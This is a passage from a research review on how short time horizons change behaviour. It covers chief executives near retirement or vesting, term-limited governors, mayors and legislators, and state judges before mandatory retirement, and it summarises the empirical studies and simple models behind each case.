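An executive with longer to serve has no reason to do this, because the bad news would come out while he was still there to suffer for it. In an unusual result, research falls even when the retiring executive owns the whole firm, because he still has to sell it. Ramanan and Gong illustrate the pattern with the drug company Eli Lilly, whose R&D fell from 20.75 percent of revenue in 2005 to 18.76 percent in 2007. Its chief executive's retirement was announced that year, shortly after the firm had publicised encouraging news about its drugs. Under his successor, R&D rose to 21.13 percent of revenue.

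One company is weak evidence, and two parts of the argument look doubtful. Shareholders can see total research spending but can't judge which projects deserved the money, so an executive could still make a bad cut openly. Dechow and Sloan also found smaller cuts where executives held more stock, whereas in this model owning shares gives executives a reason to mislead investors. Still, if the model is right, a short horizon would cause the final-year cut, but the misconduct would lie in the announcements, and the cut would be a precaution against it. Researchers could separately check the model's prediction that retiring executives release good research news more often, and bad news less often, than executives with years to go.

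These studies give only weak support to the claim that chief executives generally cut research because they are about to retire. Some may do so, but later work has given good reasons to distrust the comparison behind the original finding, and several studies with different designs found no cut on average.

### When something else shortens the horizon

Several later studies avoid the difficulties of studying retirement by looking for something else that brings the end closer, or brings the money forward.

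In a 2011 working paper, Moqi Xu studied how chief executives' investment changes as their employment contracts run out. The parties to a fixed-term contract agree its end date years in advance, so business conditions in the final year can't have determined it. strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies* summarises the results, which cover 3,717 contracts at 2,371 American firms between 1989 and 2008. Chief executives spent about 20 percent more on capital projects in the first year of a five-year contract than in the last. Investment fell by 8 percent in the second-to-last year and by another 9 percent in the last. Together, these falls come to about 16 percent, so if they refer to the same kind of spending, they account for nearly the whole gap between the first year and the last. Firms in the final phase of a contract were no more profitable than others.

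But the board may renew the contract, so an executive hoping to stay has a strong reason to protect their reputation. Xu's result shows that executives invest less as their job security runs out, and part of the cause may be concern about their careers rather than a lack of it. Chief executives whose firms could dismiss them at any time invested much less throughout their tenure, which is consistent with this explanation.

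Other researchers have looked at when executives can sell their shares. Firms usually pay executives partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a set price, that vest (can be sold or used) only after several years. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, measured how much of each chief executive's equity was due to vest in the coming year, using a main sample of 2,047 firms from 2006 to 2010. The firm had mostly settled this amount several years earlier, when it granted the equity, so current research opportunities are unlikely to have influenced it much.

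R&D growth, as a share of the firm's assets, was 0.11 percentage points lower for executives three quarters of the way up the ranking by vesting equity than for those a quarter of the way up. That difference is 37 percent of average growth but only 2 percent of the average ratio of R&D to assets, or about $1 million a year. Firms with a lot of vesting equity were also more likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by a narrow margin, though no more likely to beat them by a wide one. This is what one would expect if executives were trimming budgets to meet the forecasts. Investors reacted less favorably to these firms' results than to similar results elsewhere, so they seem to have partly recognized what was happening.

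Edmans and colleagues are cautious about claiming that vesting causes lower investment, because boards might time it for years in which they expect few good projects. Boards would have to foresee those years well ahead, however, and even then they would presumably choose them because they believed that vesting discourages investment.

A 2005 change in American accounting rules, FAS 123-R, provided a sharper test. It made firms deduct the cost of option pay from profit, including options already granted but not yet vested. Firms could avoid the charge on those existing options by letting them vest immediately. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 firms that did this. Immediate vesting cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78 percent, the largest shortening of the executives' time horizons at these firms in ten years.

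The firms chose whether to speed up the vesting, but the timing depended largely on when their financial years ended. The rule took effect with the first financial year starting after 15 June 2005, so firms whose years ended between June and December had to comply before firms whose years ended between January and May. The two groups were otherwise very similar, and each was more likely to speed up vesting in the year before its own deadline. Ladika and Sautner found that combined investment in R&D and capital projects fell by $14 million at the median firm. Profits and share prices then rose for a while. Over the following year, the executives increased their use of options by 65 percent and sold most of the shares they received.

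These two studies are the clearest evidence that a shorter financial horizon reduces investment, but most of the executives in them weren't leaving. The studies show what happens when executives are paid before the consequences of their decisions appear, which is one part of the last-period problem but can also happen in mid-career. In a 2005 survey that Edmans and colleagues cite, 78 percent of executives said they would give up long-term value to meet profit targets, and most of them were almost certainly not about to retire.

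### When a shorter career helps shareholders

Personal misfortune comes closer to an ideal experiment. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) searched the news for American chief executives who, between 1992 and 2015, fell seriously ill or had a close relative fall seriously ill or die. They found 60 usable cases in which the executive stayed on afterwards. These executives were more likely to leave and had less time left in office than others, even after adjusting for age. The same person ran the firm before and after the event, so differences between executives can't explain the results.

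Relative to similar firms, R&D fell by 0.75 percentage points of assets, from an average of 6.52 percent, and capital spending fell by 1.84 points, from an average of 3.10 percent. The second drop is large enough to call for some caution, since there were 60 cases. The firms also paid out more cash to shareholders, and both their operating results and their share returns improved. Aktas and colleagues found no increase in manipulated accounts or in the executives' pay. They conclude that the executives had probably been cutting waste, although the spending cuts alone would fit the usual account of executives near retirement.

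Serious illness or grief could also change how an executive works for reasons unrelated to the horizon, such as exhaustion or a different view of what matters. And the improvement in performance came mainly from firms whose executives had originally expected to stay for a long time. Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that every cut in investment is harmful.

Executives can keep the approaching end of their careers private. Sergio Marchionne, who ran the carmaker Fiat Chrysler, had cancer treatment for more than a year while still in the job, and the company learned the details only after he died in July 2018. American executives don't have to disclose an illness as long as they can still do their work. Shareholders may therefore be relying on an executive's long horizon after it has shortened.

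Takeovers are another case where a short horizon helps. The chief executive of a company that is bought often loses the job. At 55 this can mean giving up ten years of high pay, a strong reason to fight off an offer that shareholders would like to accept, but an executive of 65 has little left to lose. Jenter and Lewellen reported in 2015, in a study that Aktas and colleagues discuss, that chief executives near retirement resist takeovers less, and that the wish to retire at 65 makes them more likely to sell the company. They think this benefits shareholders. Aktas and colleagues did not find that chief executives were more likely to sell after personal shocks, perhaps because selling a company takes planning and these executives had no time for it.

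### What boards can do about it

A board that expects the problem can adjust the executive's pay. Liu and Liu's *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* describes a 2004 study by Cheng, who found that the value of chief executives' yearly option grants rose and fell with R&D spending as retirement approached, but showed no such link when there was no problem to correct. Huson and colleagues later found that, when setting pay before voluntary departures, boards gave less weight to profits from discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to move profit from one year to another.

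The studies that found no cuts may also be explained by boards usually stopping retiring executives who are tempted to make them. Liu and Liu tested this on 13,606 yearly records from S&P 1500 firms between 1998 and 2011. Executives in their last two years were more likely to cut R&D if they had more power over the board, or if the directors had served for a long time. The first result is roughly what one would expect if the temptation is real and weak supervision lets executives act on it. In Britain, however, Conyon and Florou found that neither separating the jobs of chief executive and chairman nor the size of the board made a difference to final-year investment.

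In a separate 1992 paper, Gibbons and Murphy argued that as career concerns fade, bonuses must provide more of the incentive to make an effort, so the link between pay and results should be strongest just before retirement. They found support for this in the relation between chief executives' pay and stock-market performance. However, strengthening that link also increases the reward for making results look better than they are.

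Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, explain why even the best contract can't fully prevent executives from manipulating performance near retirement. In their model, an executive can raise current performance by working harder or by manipulation, which harms the firm later. Paying for year-five results rewards effort that year and discourages manipulation in years one to four, because earlier manipulation would lower those results. It also encourages manipulation in year five. Early in a career, the board can offset this incentive with pay for later years' results, but near retirement few such years are left.

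In the model, the best contract keeps some of the executive's pay tied to the firm after he retires, to limit manipulation. But a retired executive can no longer influence results, so this pay exposes him to luck without encouraging further effort, and a cautious person will demand extra pay for accepting that risk. Beyond some point, the firm does better to tolerate some manipulation. The contract delays pay in the early years, lets it vest increasingly fast as retirement approaches, and speeds up vesting after good results. Manipulation then grows in the executive's last years in office. If the model is roughly right, finding some manipulation before retirement doesn't show that the board was careless.

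Pensions are a form of deferred pay, but they can discourage executives near retirement from investing in research. A defined-benefit pension promises a set income, which makes the retired executive something like a lender to the firm. A lender gains nothing extra if a risky research project succeeds and may lose money if the firm gets into trouble. Kabir and colleagues found that these pensions led British chief executives close to retirement to reduce R&D, but did not have this effect on the average executive.

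Unlike a pension that officials forfeit for misconduct, a pension based on the firm's final profits before an executive retires gives the executive another reason to inflate those profits, unless the firm can take the money back later. Liu and Liu cite a 2009 study by Kalyta, which found that executives with such pensions used accruals to increase reported profit in the years before they retired. Share prices also fell around these executives' retirements, but not around retirements in general.

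Executives can also hope for a board seat after they retire, which extends their horizon without any payment from the firm. Brickley, Linck and Coles (1999), whose study Lammertink summarises, found that a chief executive's chance of staying on the same firm's board after retirement depended mainly on share returns, while the chance of joining other firms' boards depended mainly on accounting profit. They suggest that a seat on the firm's own board could reduce the horizon problem. It also keeps the former executive around when old decisions turn out badly. The prospect of seats on other boards is a more doubtful remedy. It gives the executive a reputation to protect, but if other boards judge that reputation by recent profits, cancelling a research project may improve it.

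## Elected officials in a final term

Many elected officials know from the day they take office when they must leave. Most American states limit how long a governor can serve, and Brazilian mayors can hold office for only two terms in a row. Elections are supposed to give officials a reason to serve voters well, as the prospect of repeat business does for advisers and their clients. Voters can't see how hard a governor works, but they can look at the results and refuse another term. A lame duck, an official who is still in office but cannot or will not stand again, doesn't face that threat.

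Because term limits differ between states and have changed over time, researchers can compare officials who hold the same job, only some of whom can run for reelection.

### Governors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared American governors who could run again with governors who could not, using data from 1950 to 1986. Their regression, which the lecture slides *Lecture 12 Politicians II* set out, has roughly this form:

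taxes per person = state level + year level + L (if the governor cannot run again) + effects of state income, population and similar factors + chance

The state level accounts for anything permanent about a state, such as a long-standing preference for large budgets, and the year level accounts for anything that affected every state at once, such as a national recession. L is the typical difference in taxes, after accounting for both, between a state's years under a lame duck and its years under a governor who could run again. The same regression works for spending or any other policy.

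Besley and Case found that taxes and spending were higher under governors who could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. Budgets in states with term limits therefore moved in a cycle, and state income was lower when the limit applied.

This difference between the parties may arise because voters tend to punish governors for rapid growth in taxes and spending. A governor who wants to spend more than voters do therefore has to hold back until the last term. If this explanation is right, a last term changes policy only when the official's preferences differ from the voters'.

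In *Political Institutions and Policy Choices* (2002), Besley and Case repeated the analysis with data up to the mid-1990s and found that the difference between lame ducks and other governors had gradually disappeared. They suspected that they had left something out of the regression but didn't know what.

### Separating accountability from competence

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) proposed in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* that Besley and Case had put two kinds of lame duck in the same category. In the 1950s and 1960s, most governors who faced a term limit could serve only one term. States then moved to a two-term limit, until only Virginia still had a one-term limit. As a result, the typical lame duck changed from a first-term governor in 1955 to one who had already won re-election in 1995.

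The two kinds of lame duck have equally little to gain from pleasing voters, but voters have had a chance to remove the worst governors before a second term begins. Alt and colleagues use "accountability" for the effect of wanting another term, and "competence" for the effect of having survived an election and gained experience. These correspond roughly to the incentive and selection effects described earlier, except that competence also includes what a governor learns on the job.

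A simplified version of their model shows why researchers have to choose the comparison carefully. In it, half of all new governors are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and succeed 60 percent of the time if they don't. Incompetent governors always fail. Voters see only success or failure, and they re-elect governors who succeed.

| Governor | Chance of being competent | Works hard if competent? | Chance of success |
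| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First term, one-term limit | 50% | No | 30% |
| First term, two-term limit | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Second term, two-term limit | 100% | No | 60% |
| Second term, no limit | 100% | Yes | 100% |

For a competent governor in the first of two possible terms, hard work raises the chance of success, and therefore of re-election, by 40 percentage points. The governor works hard if and only if the burden of doing so is less than 0.4 times the discounted value of a second term. The table is based on the assumption that this condition holds.

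Every lame duck slacks, but in states with a two-term limit, lame ducks still do better than governors who can run again, by 60 percent to 50. Someone who looked only at those states might conclude that lame ducks don't slack. The accountability effect is the difference between first-term governors who can run again (50 percent) and first-term governors who can't (30 percent). The competence effect is the difference between second-term lame ducks (60 percent) and first-term lame ducks (30 percent).

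Alt and colleagues made these comparisons in the 14 states that changed their limit for governors from one term to two between 1950 and 2000. They controlled for the state, the year, each state's own trend, the party in power and the governor's previous political experience. The table gives the differences from newcomers who could not run again.

| Measure | Newcomers who could run again (accountability) | Second-term lame ducks (competence) |
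| --- | --- | --- |
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest on state debt | 0.058 points lower | 0.068 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The effects of accountability and competence are about the same size on every measure, which is enough to explain the puzzle. Under the old one-term laws, a lame duck spent about 4.8 percent more than a newcomer who could run again. Under the two-term laws, the difference was only about 0.7 percent, because greater competence made up for most of the lost accountability. As states changed their laws, the average difference between lame ducks and other governors shrank towards zero, although losing the chance of re-election may have mattered as much as ever.

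Some states may have changed their term-limit laws to keep an unusually good governor, which would make governors who could run again look better than they were. Alt and colleagues therefore left out whoever was in office when the law changed. The estimates for taxes hardly moved, and the others became larger or more precise. The chance of a second term might also attract better candidates. Governors' previous political experience rose after the change, but by less than two years on average, and the increase could have been due to chance.

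They also compared states that had a two-term limit throughout with states that had no limit. Second-term governors in both groups had won re-election, so the groups differed only in whether the governors could run again. Lame ducks raised about 3 percent more in taxes, and their states paid about 0.12 percentage points more in interest. The differences in spending and growth pointed the same way but were too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one above because it includes only a handful of states.

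Low spending is a questionable measure of good performance, since a governor who builds schools that voters want will also spend more. Interest costs and growth are better measures in that respect, because hardly anyone benefits when a state pays more to borrow. The results for interest costs, which show an accountability effect in both comparisons, are probably the most persuasive part of the study.

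The method can't separate selection from experience, because only governors who win re-election become experienced governors. Alt and colleagues suggest looking for governors who expected to leave office but then got the chance to run again, for example because a court struck down a term limit.

### How much future the limit takes away

A term limit takes away only the political future an official would otherwise have had. A 45-year-old governor who has to leave may lose decades in politics, while a 70-year-old was probably going to retire soon anyway. Similarly, in the earlier example, an adviser with five periods left had about four times as much to lose as an adviser with one.

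In *Term limits, time horizons and electoral accountability*, Leguizamon and Crowley (2016) tested whether the lame-duck effect depends on how much of a governor's career lies ahead, using age as a proxy. They used data on governors from 1950 to 2005 and found the effect only among younger governors. Older ones taxed and spent about the same whether or not they could run again.

This supports the theory in one way, because it suggests that governors respond to how much political future they have, not just to term limits. An older governor who can run again may therefore already behave like a lame duck. If so, studies that use such governors as the comparison group will underestimate the effect of a short horizon.

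But age should also work in the opposite direction. A young governor who reaches a term limit can still run for the Senate or take a job that depends on a good reputation, and so has more reason than an old one to behave well in the last term. Besley and Case found some evidence of this. According to Leguizamon and Crowley, retiring governors who later ran for Congress taxed and spent less than those who did not. The larger effect among the young suggests that the prospect of another office replaces only part of the incentive that re-election provided. There may also have been too few older lame ducks to detect a modest effect among them.

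Changes in term length provide another test. Twenty-one states extended their governors' terms from two years to four between 1937 and 2008. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, found that the change reduced state spending and revenue by about 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the state's economy. They suggest that re-election became more valuable because it now brought four years in office instead of two.

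The reduction came mainly from governors who could run again. It was also larger where elections were close and where more households had owned a radio in 1930, which Cipullo and colleagues treat as a sign of better-informed voters. These patterns fit an accountability effect. Longer terms also attracted candidates with more education and political experience, so part of the change could be selection. But better candidates should also have performed better in their final terms, and selection alone doesn't easily explain why the effect was concentrated among governors who could run again.

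Studies elsewhere differ on whether incentives or selection has the larger effect. Cipullo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sieg and Yoon, who found that term limits affect governors' performance much more through incentives than through selection. Gagliarducci and Nannicini, whose work Alt and colleagues summarise, found that higher pay improved the performance of Italian mayors mostly by attracting more competent people. The findings are compatible because a term limit directly changes what an official can gain from working hard, while higher pay makes the job attractive to people who would otherwise do something else.

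### Stolen money in Brazilian towns

Researchers can learn little about outright dishonesty from taxes and spending, because officials try to hide it. Some of it became measurable in Brazil in 2003, when the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing the federal money they had received. The government held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about a week in each town, checking accounts, visiting building sites and talking to residents.

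For *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) read the reports from the first 11 lotteries and added up the money involved in rigged contracts, missing funds and inflated bills. In the town of Itapetinga, for instance, the council invited bids to supply school lunches. Each notice went up one hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

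A lottery selected the towns to be audited, so mayors could not avoid an audit and auditors did not pick towns they already suspected. But whether a mayor was in a last term was not random. To isolate the effect of the term limit, Ferraz and Finan still had to compare first-term and second-term mayors and rule out other differences between them.

Of the 476 towns in the main sample, 270 had a first-term mayor and 206 a second-term mayor. On average, corruption affected 5.5 percent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. After allowing for the characteristics of the mayor and the town, Ferraz and Finan estimated that mayors who could run again stole 27 percent less. In a typical town, which received about $2 million in federal money, the difference was about $55,000.

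Their model gives a reason for this difference that also explains why it may be hard to see. A corrupt mayor in the first term comes across a chance to steal an amount r. Taking it means losing the next election. The mayor holds back if

r ≤ δ(μ + E),

where δ is the discount factor, μ is the amount the mayor can expect to steal in a second term, and E is the value of simply being mayor. If δ is 0.9, μ is 30 and E is 20, the mayor passes up any opportunity worth less than 45. In the second term there is nothing to wait for, so the mayor takes whatever is available. Part of what keeps a corrupt mayor honest at first is therefore the prospect of stealing later.

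Honest mayors always win re-election in this model, and corrupt ones win only if they limit how much they steal. Second-term mayors are therefore more honest as a group than newcomers, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of the term limit. But the comparison could also overstate the effect if the most capable politicians win re-election and are also the most capable thieves, or if mayors get better at stealing with practice.

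Ferraz and Finan checked these possibilities in several ways:

- They compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won re-election in 2000 with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost to a newcomer. Such towns should be much alike, since a few votes decided which kind of mayor they got. The result held.
- They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and who were presumably just as skilled at politics. The estimates remained about the same.
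- They compared second-term mayors with newcomers who had spent as long in politics. This did not remove the difference either, which counts against the idea that mayors simply learn to steal.
- They looked separately at violations that voters would hardly notice, such as badly stored medicine or a contract with too few bidders. Concern about re-election should make little difference to these, and Ferraz and Finan found that it didn't.

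The size of the effect also depended on whether a town had local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, the share of money stolen was 9 percentage points lower under mayors who could run again than under those who could not. In towns that had local media or a public prosecutor, the two groups behaved much alike. This makes sense for prosecutors, who can punish a mayor even in a final term. The result for the media is more surprising, because voters need information to punish a corrupt mayor, and the media might therefore be expected to strengthen the effect of elections. Perhaps press coverage also brings a risk of prosecution or disgrace, which would restrain mayors in either term.

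For Brazilian mayors, the second term is a reasonable approximation of a last period. They can return after sitting out one term, but only 12 percent of those in their second term between 2001 and 2004 won office again in 2008, and only 9 percent ran for higher office. If some of the others hoped for a comeback and behaved better because of it, the true effect of having no future in office would be larger than the estimate.

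### When the effect disappeared in Brazil

The first audits covered only one group of mayors, and later ones give less consistent results. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used the language model GPT-4 to extract the amounts from 2,197 audit reports published between 2003 and 2015, about 185,000 pages. The model's estimates of the share of money stolen had a correlation of 0.47 with those of Ferraz and Finan. Correlations between the estimates of different researchers who had read the reports themselves were only somewhat higher, at 0.48 to 0.71.

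Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under first-term mayors. The differences in the number of cases and in the share of money stolen were smaller and could have been due to chance. The difference between towns where the mayor had narrowly won and those where the mayor had narrowly lost could also have been due to chance.

The average combines years with very different results. Dahis and colleagues found a clear difference between first-term and second-term mayors in 2003 and 2004, the years that Ferraz and Finan studied. There was almost no difference from 2005 to 2012, but it returned from 2013 to 2015. Errors in the language model's reading of the reports probably don't explain why the difference nearly disappeared, because two hand-coded datasets also show almost no effect after 2004.

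The most interesting explanation is that the threat of prosecution temporarily replaced the threat of losing an election. Mayors who won office in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than mayors who won in 2000. The risk then fell sharply for those who won in 2012, when the difference between first-term and second-term mayors returned. A conviction, unlike an election loss, can hurt a mayor who is about to leave politics. The threat of one should therefore make mayors behave in their last term more as they do in earlier terms, much as a client can influence a retiring adviser by being able to withhold payment.

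Dahis and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a 2018 study by Avis and others, which found that an audit raised the probability of later legal action by 20 percent and reduced later corruption by 8 percent. But there are only four terms of office to compare, and many other things changed between them. The Workers' Party grew rapidly and may have recruited less carefully as it did, which could also explain part of the pattern, although only one of the datasets clearly supports this. Dahis and colleagues found no sign that second-term mayors had become more interested in higher office.

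The original finding therefore seems sound for the years it covers, but 27 percent is not a general measure of how much more officials steal in their last term. It may apply only where elections are the main deterrent to corruption.

### How legislators vote and how hard they work

Legislators leave a more detailed record than governors or mayors, because researchers can see both how they voted and whether they turned up. In *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes*, Bronars and Lott (1997) used members' last terms in the US House of Representatives to test whether campaign donations buy votes. Politicians tend to vote the way their donors would like, which could mean that donations buy votes or that donors support politicians who already agree with them. A politician who is about to retire has little use for further donations, so if donations had been buying votes, those votes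 should now move away from what the donors want.

Donations fell in members' final term. Among members who retired between 1977 and 1990 and had received corporate money in the term before, the average from corporate political committees dropped from $34,700 to $5,600, in 1982 dollars. Among those who had received labour union money, the average from unions dropped from $20,200 to $3,300. Yet members' votes hardly changed, which suggests that donors had mostly backed people who shared their views.

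The same reasoning applies to voters. If they elect politicians who want roughly what they want, those politicians will keep voting as the voters would like even when nobody can punish them. In the honesty condition, the gain from cheating, G, is close to zero for such a politician, who will therefore behave the same way without a reputation to protect.

Unchanged votes have at least two other possible explanations. Retiring members may hope that an interest group will give them or their children a job, and so still have a reputation to protect. Bronars and Lott therefore took account of what members and their children did after the members retired. Or members may have ignored voters and donors throughout their careers, so the last term gave them no new freedom. Attendance helps test this second explanation, because a member who had always done as he pleased would have no reason to start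 missing more votes in the last term.

Alt and colleagues summarise two studies, by VanBeek in 1991 and by Lott and Bronars in 1993, which found that retiring legislators voted less often but did not find statistically significant changes in how they voted. Almost all legislators can gain from missing votes, since turning up takes time and effort even when they agree with a bill, but only those who disagree with their voters can gain from changing how they vote.

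Researchers have argued for longer about whether votes also change. Alt and colleagues list three studies, by Figlio, Tien, and Snyder and Ting, that found members voting closer to their own views in their final term. *Severing the Electoral Connection* (Rothenberg and Sanders, 2000) also found that departing members' votes shifted. Carson and colleagues re-examined that result in 2004 and found that the shift disappeared when they changed the method. If departing members do follow their own views more closely, the change seems small enough that whether researchers detect it depends on how they measure it.

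Members of Congress usually decide when to retire, so illness, boredom or a new job could cause both the missed votes and the departure. State legislators who reach a term limit provide a cleaner test. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, followed state legislators over time and found that they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes once they could no longer seek re-election. The study found little evidence of a systematic change in the positions these legislators took. The pattern in Congress also appears among people who had no choice about leaving, which makes it much more likely that being in a final term caused it.

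### Local spending in a legislator's last term

Voters in a legislator's district may want something that is bad for the state as a whole. Suppose a state has 100 equal districts, and a $1 million project would bring one of them $200,000 in benefits. That district pays only $10,000 of the cost, so its voters gain $190,000, while the state as a whole loses $800,000. Those voters will favour a legislator who gets the project approved. If every district gets a project like this, all of them end up worse off.

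Aidt and Shvets (2010), in *Collective Decisions and Electoral Incentives*, studied state spending in legislators' districts in Arizona, Colorado, Louisiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma and South Dakota between 1992 and 2005. They compared how much each district received during its legislator's last permitted term with how much it received during the same legislator's earlier terms. Because they compared each legislator only with himself or herself, the result can't come from voters having kept the legislators who were best at bringing in money.

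Districts received about $14 less per person in a legislator's last term. Aidt and Shvets explain this with a model in which some legislators care only about their own district and others care about the whole state. Those who care about the whole state may have to act as if they care only about their district to win re-election. Those who do care only about their district may even spend more than they would like, to prove that they aren't pretending. In the last term, both can do what they think best, and spending falls.

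On this account, the last term removes a harmful incentive. The legislator had a reputation among local voters for something that harmed everyone else, much as a chief executive who wants to keep a well-paid job may resist a takeover that shareholders would welcome. Whether the change is good depends on whose interests one counts, since voters in the district lose money.

A simpler explanation is that legislators in their last term stop making an effort for their districts. Aidt and Shvets tested this and found no support for it. Fouirnaies and Hall later found a drop in bills and committee work, which makes the explanation harder to dismiss entirely, because securing money for a district also takes work. Both explanations may be partly right, and they have very different implications for whether voters should want term limits.

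### How parties and voters respond

A party has a motive to restrain its departing governors because it usually has another election to fight after they leave, just as the remaining partners in a firm have a motive to check the work of one who is about to retire. An earlier version of Besley and Case's *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices* (1993) reported that the Democratic party appeared to do worse in the election after a lame-duck Democrat's term. Voters seem to have punished the party when they could no longer punish the governor.

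The motive does not seem to have been strong enough to stop Democratic governors from taxing and spending more. A party can offer a loyal lame duck another nomination or a job, but it has little to offer someone who wants to leave politics. A politician who hopes that a child or chosen successor will win the seat may need less supervision, and Leguizamon and Crowley mention several studies of whether such hopes reduce last-term problems.

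Voters also have to decide whether to create a lame duck, since re-electing a governor under a two-term limit means accepting four years of weak incentives. In the example above, voters accept this because a competent governor who slacks succeeds 60 percent of the time, while a newcomer who may work hard succeeds only 50 percent of the time. If 70 percent of newcomers were competent, voters would do better to replace every governor after one term. But a governor who expected this would have no reason to work hard in the first term either.

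*Replacement and Reputation* (2025) examines a similar difficulty in a model where some politicians want to do a good job for its own sake. Replacing officials can always lead to good long-run results, but it guarantees them only where elections cannot provide strong incentives. Where elections can provide them, politics can fall into a trap in which a good record leads an incumbent to shirk and voters rationally respond by replacing incumbents too often. Expectations sustain the trap, so two places with identical laws could end up with very different governments. The model is deliberately simple, and nobody has yet shown that real electorates fall into such a trap.

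Voters who keep a good governor for a final term can limit any harm the governor does by electing a legislature controlled by the other party, which must then approve the governor's plans. Schelker (2018), in *Lame ducks and divided government*, found that American states were about 8 to 10 percent more likely to have divided government when the governor was a lame duck. He interprets this as voters deliberately controlling someone they can no longer remove, but they may also have grown tired of the governor's party. Divided government is a better check on a governor who wants to overspend than on one who has stopped working, because a legislature can refuse to pass a budget but can't make a governor work longer hours.

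## Judges in their last term before mandatory retirement

Most American state supreme court judges serve for a fixed number of years and then need approval to stay. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) lists the rules for 1995 to 1998. In 21 states judges ran for re-election against any challenger, and in seven of these they ran under a party label. In 17 states they faced a retention vote, in which voters say yes or no to a judge who has no opponent. The governor decided in four states, the legislature in four and a judicial commission in Hawaii. Only Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island let judges stay without further approval.

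About two-thirds of the states set a mandatory retirement age for judges, usually 70 or a little more. In a state with six-year terms and a limit of 70, a judge who wins a new term at 66 knows from the start that it is the last. The judge's performance doesn't change the retirement date, just as a governor's performance doesn't change a term limit. But the judges who reach that date are still a somewhat selected group, because others leave early or lose their seats.

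For judges, however, the wish to keep the job can pull against honest work. Suppose a judge believes that the law favours a citizen who is suing the state, and that the governor will decide on reappointment in n years. Ruling against the state lowers the chance of reappointment by x. Another term is worth V to the judge, and voting against one's own reading of the law costs C in conscience. The judge sides with the state if

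δⁿ·x·V > C.

With V = 100, x = 2 percent, C = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the judge follows the law with three years to go, when the left-hand side is 1.46 and therefore below C, but sides with the state with two years to go, when it is 1.62 and above C. In the last term the judge cannot be reappointed, and so follows the law again.

### Votes for the government

Shepherd looked for this pattern in a database of virtually every state supreme court decision from 1995 to 1998, covering more than 28,000 cases and 470 judges. Judges cast nearly 25,000 votes in the civil cases that had part of the state government on one side. She estimated how the likelihood of judges voting for the government's side varied with the way they kept their seats. Her regression controlled for each judge's ideology and years on the court, the issue in the case, the type of opponent, the year and several features of the state.

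She used judges who face retention votes as the comparison group because they are unlikely to lose their seats. In ten states between 1964 and 1998, only 52 of 4,588 such judges lost. The table gives the differences from that group in percentage points.

| Who decides whether the judge stays | All terms | Change for each year closer to the decision | Last term before mandatory retirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
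| Governor | +6 | +1.6 | +4 (not significant) |
| Legislature | +9 | +1.0 | +11 |
| Voters, partisan election | +3 (not significant) | +0.5 | 0 (not significant) |
| Voters, nonpartisan election | +1 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |

A judge's likelihood of siding with the government rises by 1.6 points a year as the governor's decision approaches, so a judge one year from the decision is about 8 points more likely to do so than a similar judge six years from it. This rise counts against the idea that judges merely feel loyal to whoever appointed them, since loyalty should be strongest soon after the appointment. In California and New Hampshire, where governors appoint judges but don't decide whether they stay, judges were 8 points less likely than the comparison group to favour the government, though two states are weak evidence.

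Shepherd concludes that the effect disappears in the last term for judges who depended on the governor, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimated effect falls from 6 points to 4, and the last-term estimate is based on a tenth as many votes. Its plausible range is about -7 to 15 points, so the effect may have vanished or may not have changed.

In the states where the legislature decides, the effect clearly did not vanish in judges' last term. Shepherd thinks political loyalty explains this, but the law in those four states may instead favour the government more in every term. She could not adjust for permanent differences between states, because almost no state changed its system during the four years. The rise as the decision approaches is better evidence of pressure, since a state's permanent features can't easily explain why judges change their votes during a term.

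### Death sentences

Judges under electoral pressure can often avoid a controversial case by declining to hear it, but death sentences go to the state supreme court automatically. In the 1990s the public in every state strongly supported capital punishment, so a judge who worried about re-election knew that it was safer to vote to uphold the sentence.

In a 2014 paper, the political scientist Melinda Gann Hall analyzed more than 8,000 votes in death penalty cases from 1995 to 1998, drawn from the same database. She considered three sources of electoral danger: a judge's unsafe seat, competitive elections to the court in general, and one party's control of both the governorship and the legislature. She then used her statistical model to predict how a liberal judge chosen in a nonpartisan election in a conservative state would vote.

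When competitive court elections were the only one of the three dangers present, the predicted chance of a vote to reverse the death sentence was 28 percent for judges who could run again and 34 percent for judges in their last term. When all three were present, it was about 17 percent for judges who could run again and 62 percent for those in their last term.

One would expect the fall from 28 to 17 percent if judges respond to the danger of losing. The rise from 34 to 62 percent is harder to explain, because electoral danger should no longer matter to judges who can't run again, and the two figures should be about equal. Perhaps judges who have held back for years go further when they are free to. But few liberal judges in conservative states can have been in their last term and under all three kinds of danger at once. The model may therefore be relying on too little data, which makes the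 direction of the result more believable than the 45-point gap between 17 and 62 percent.

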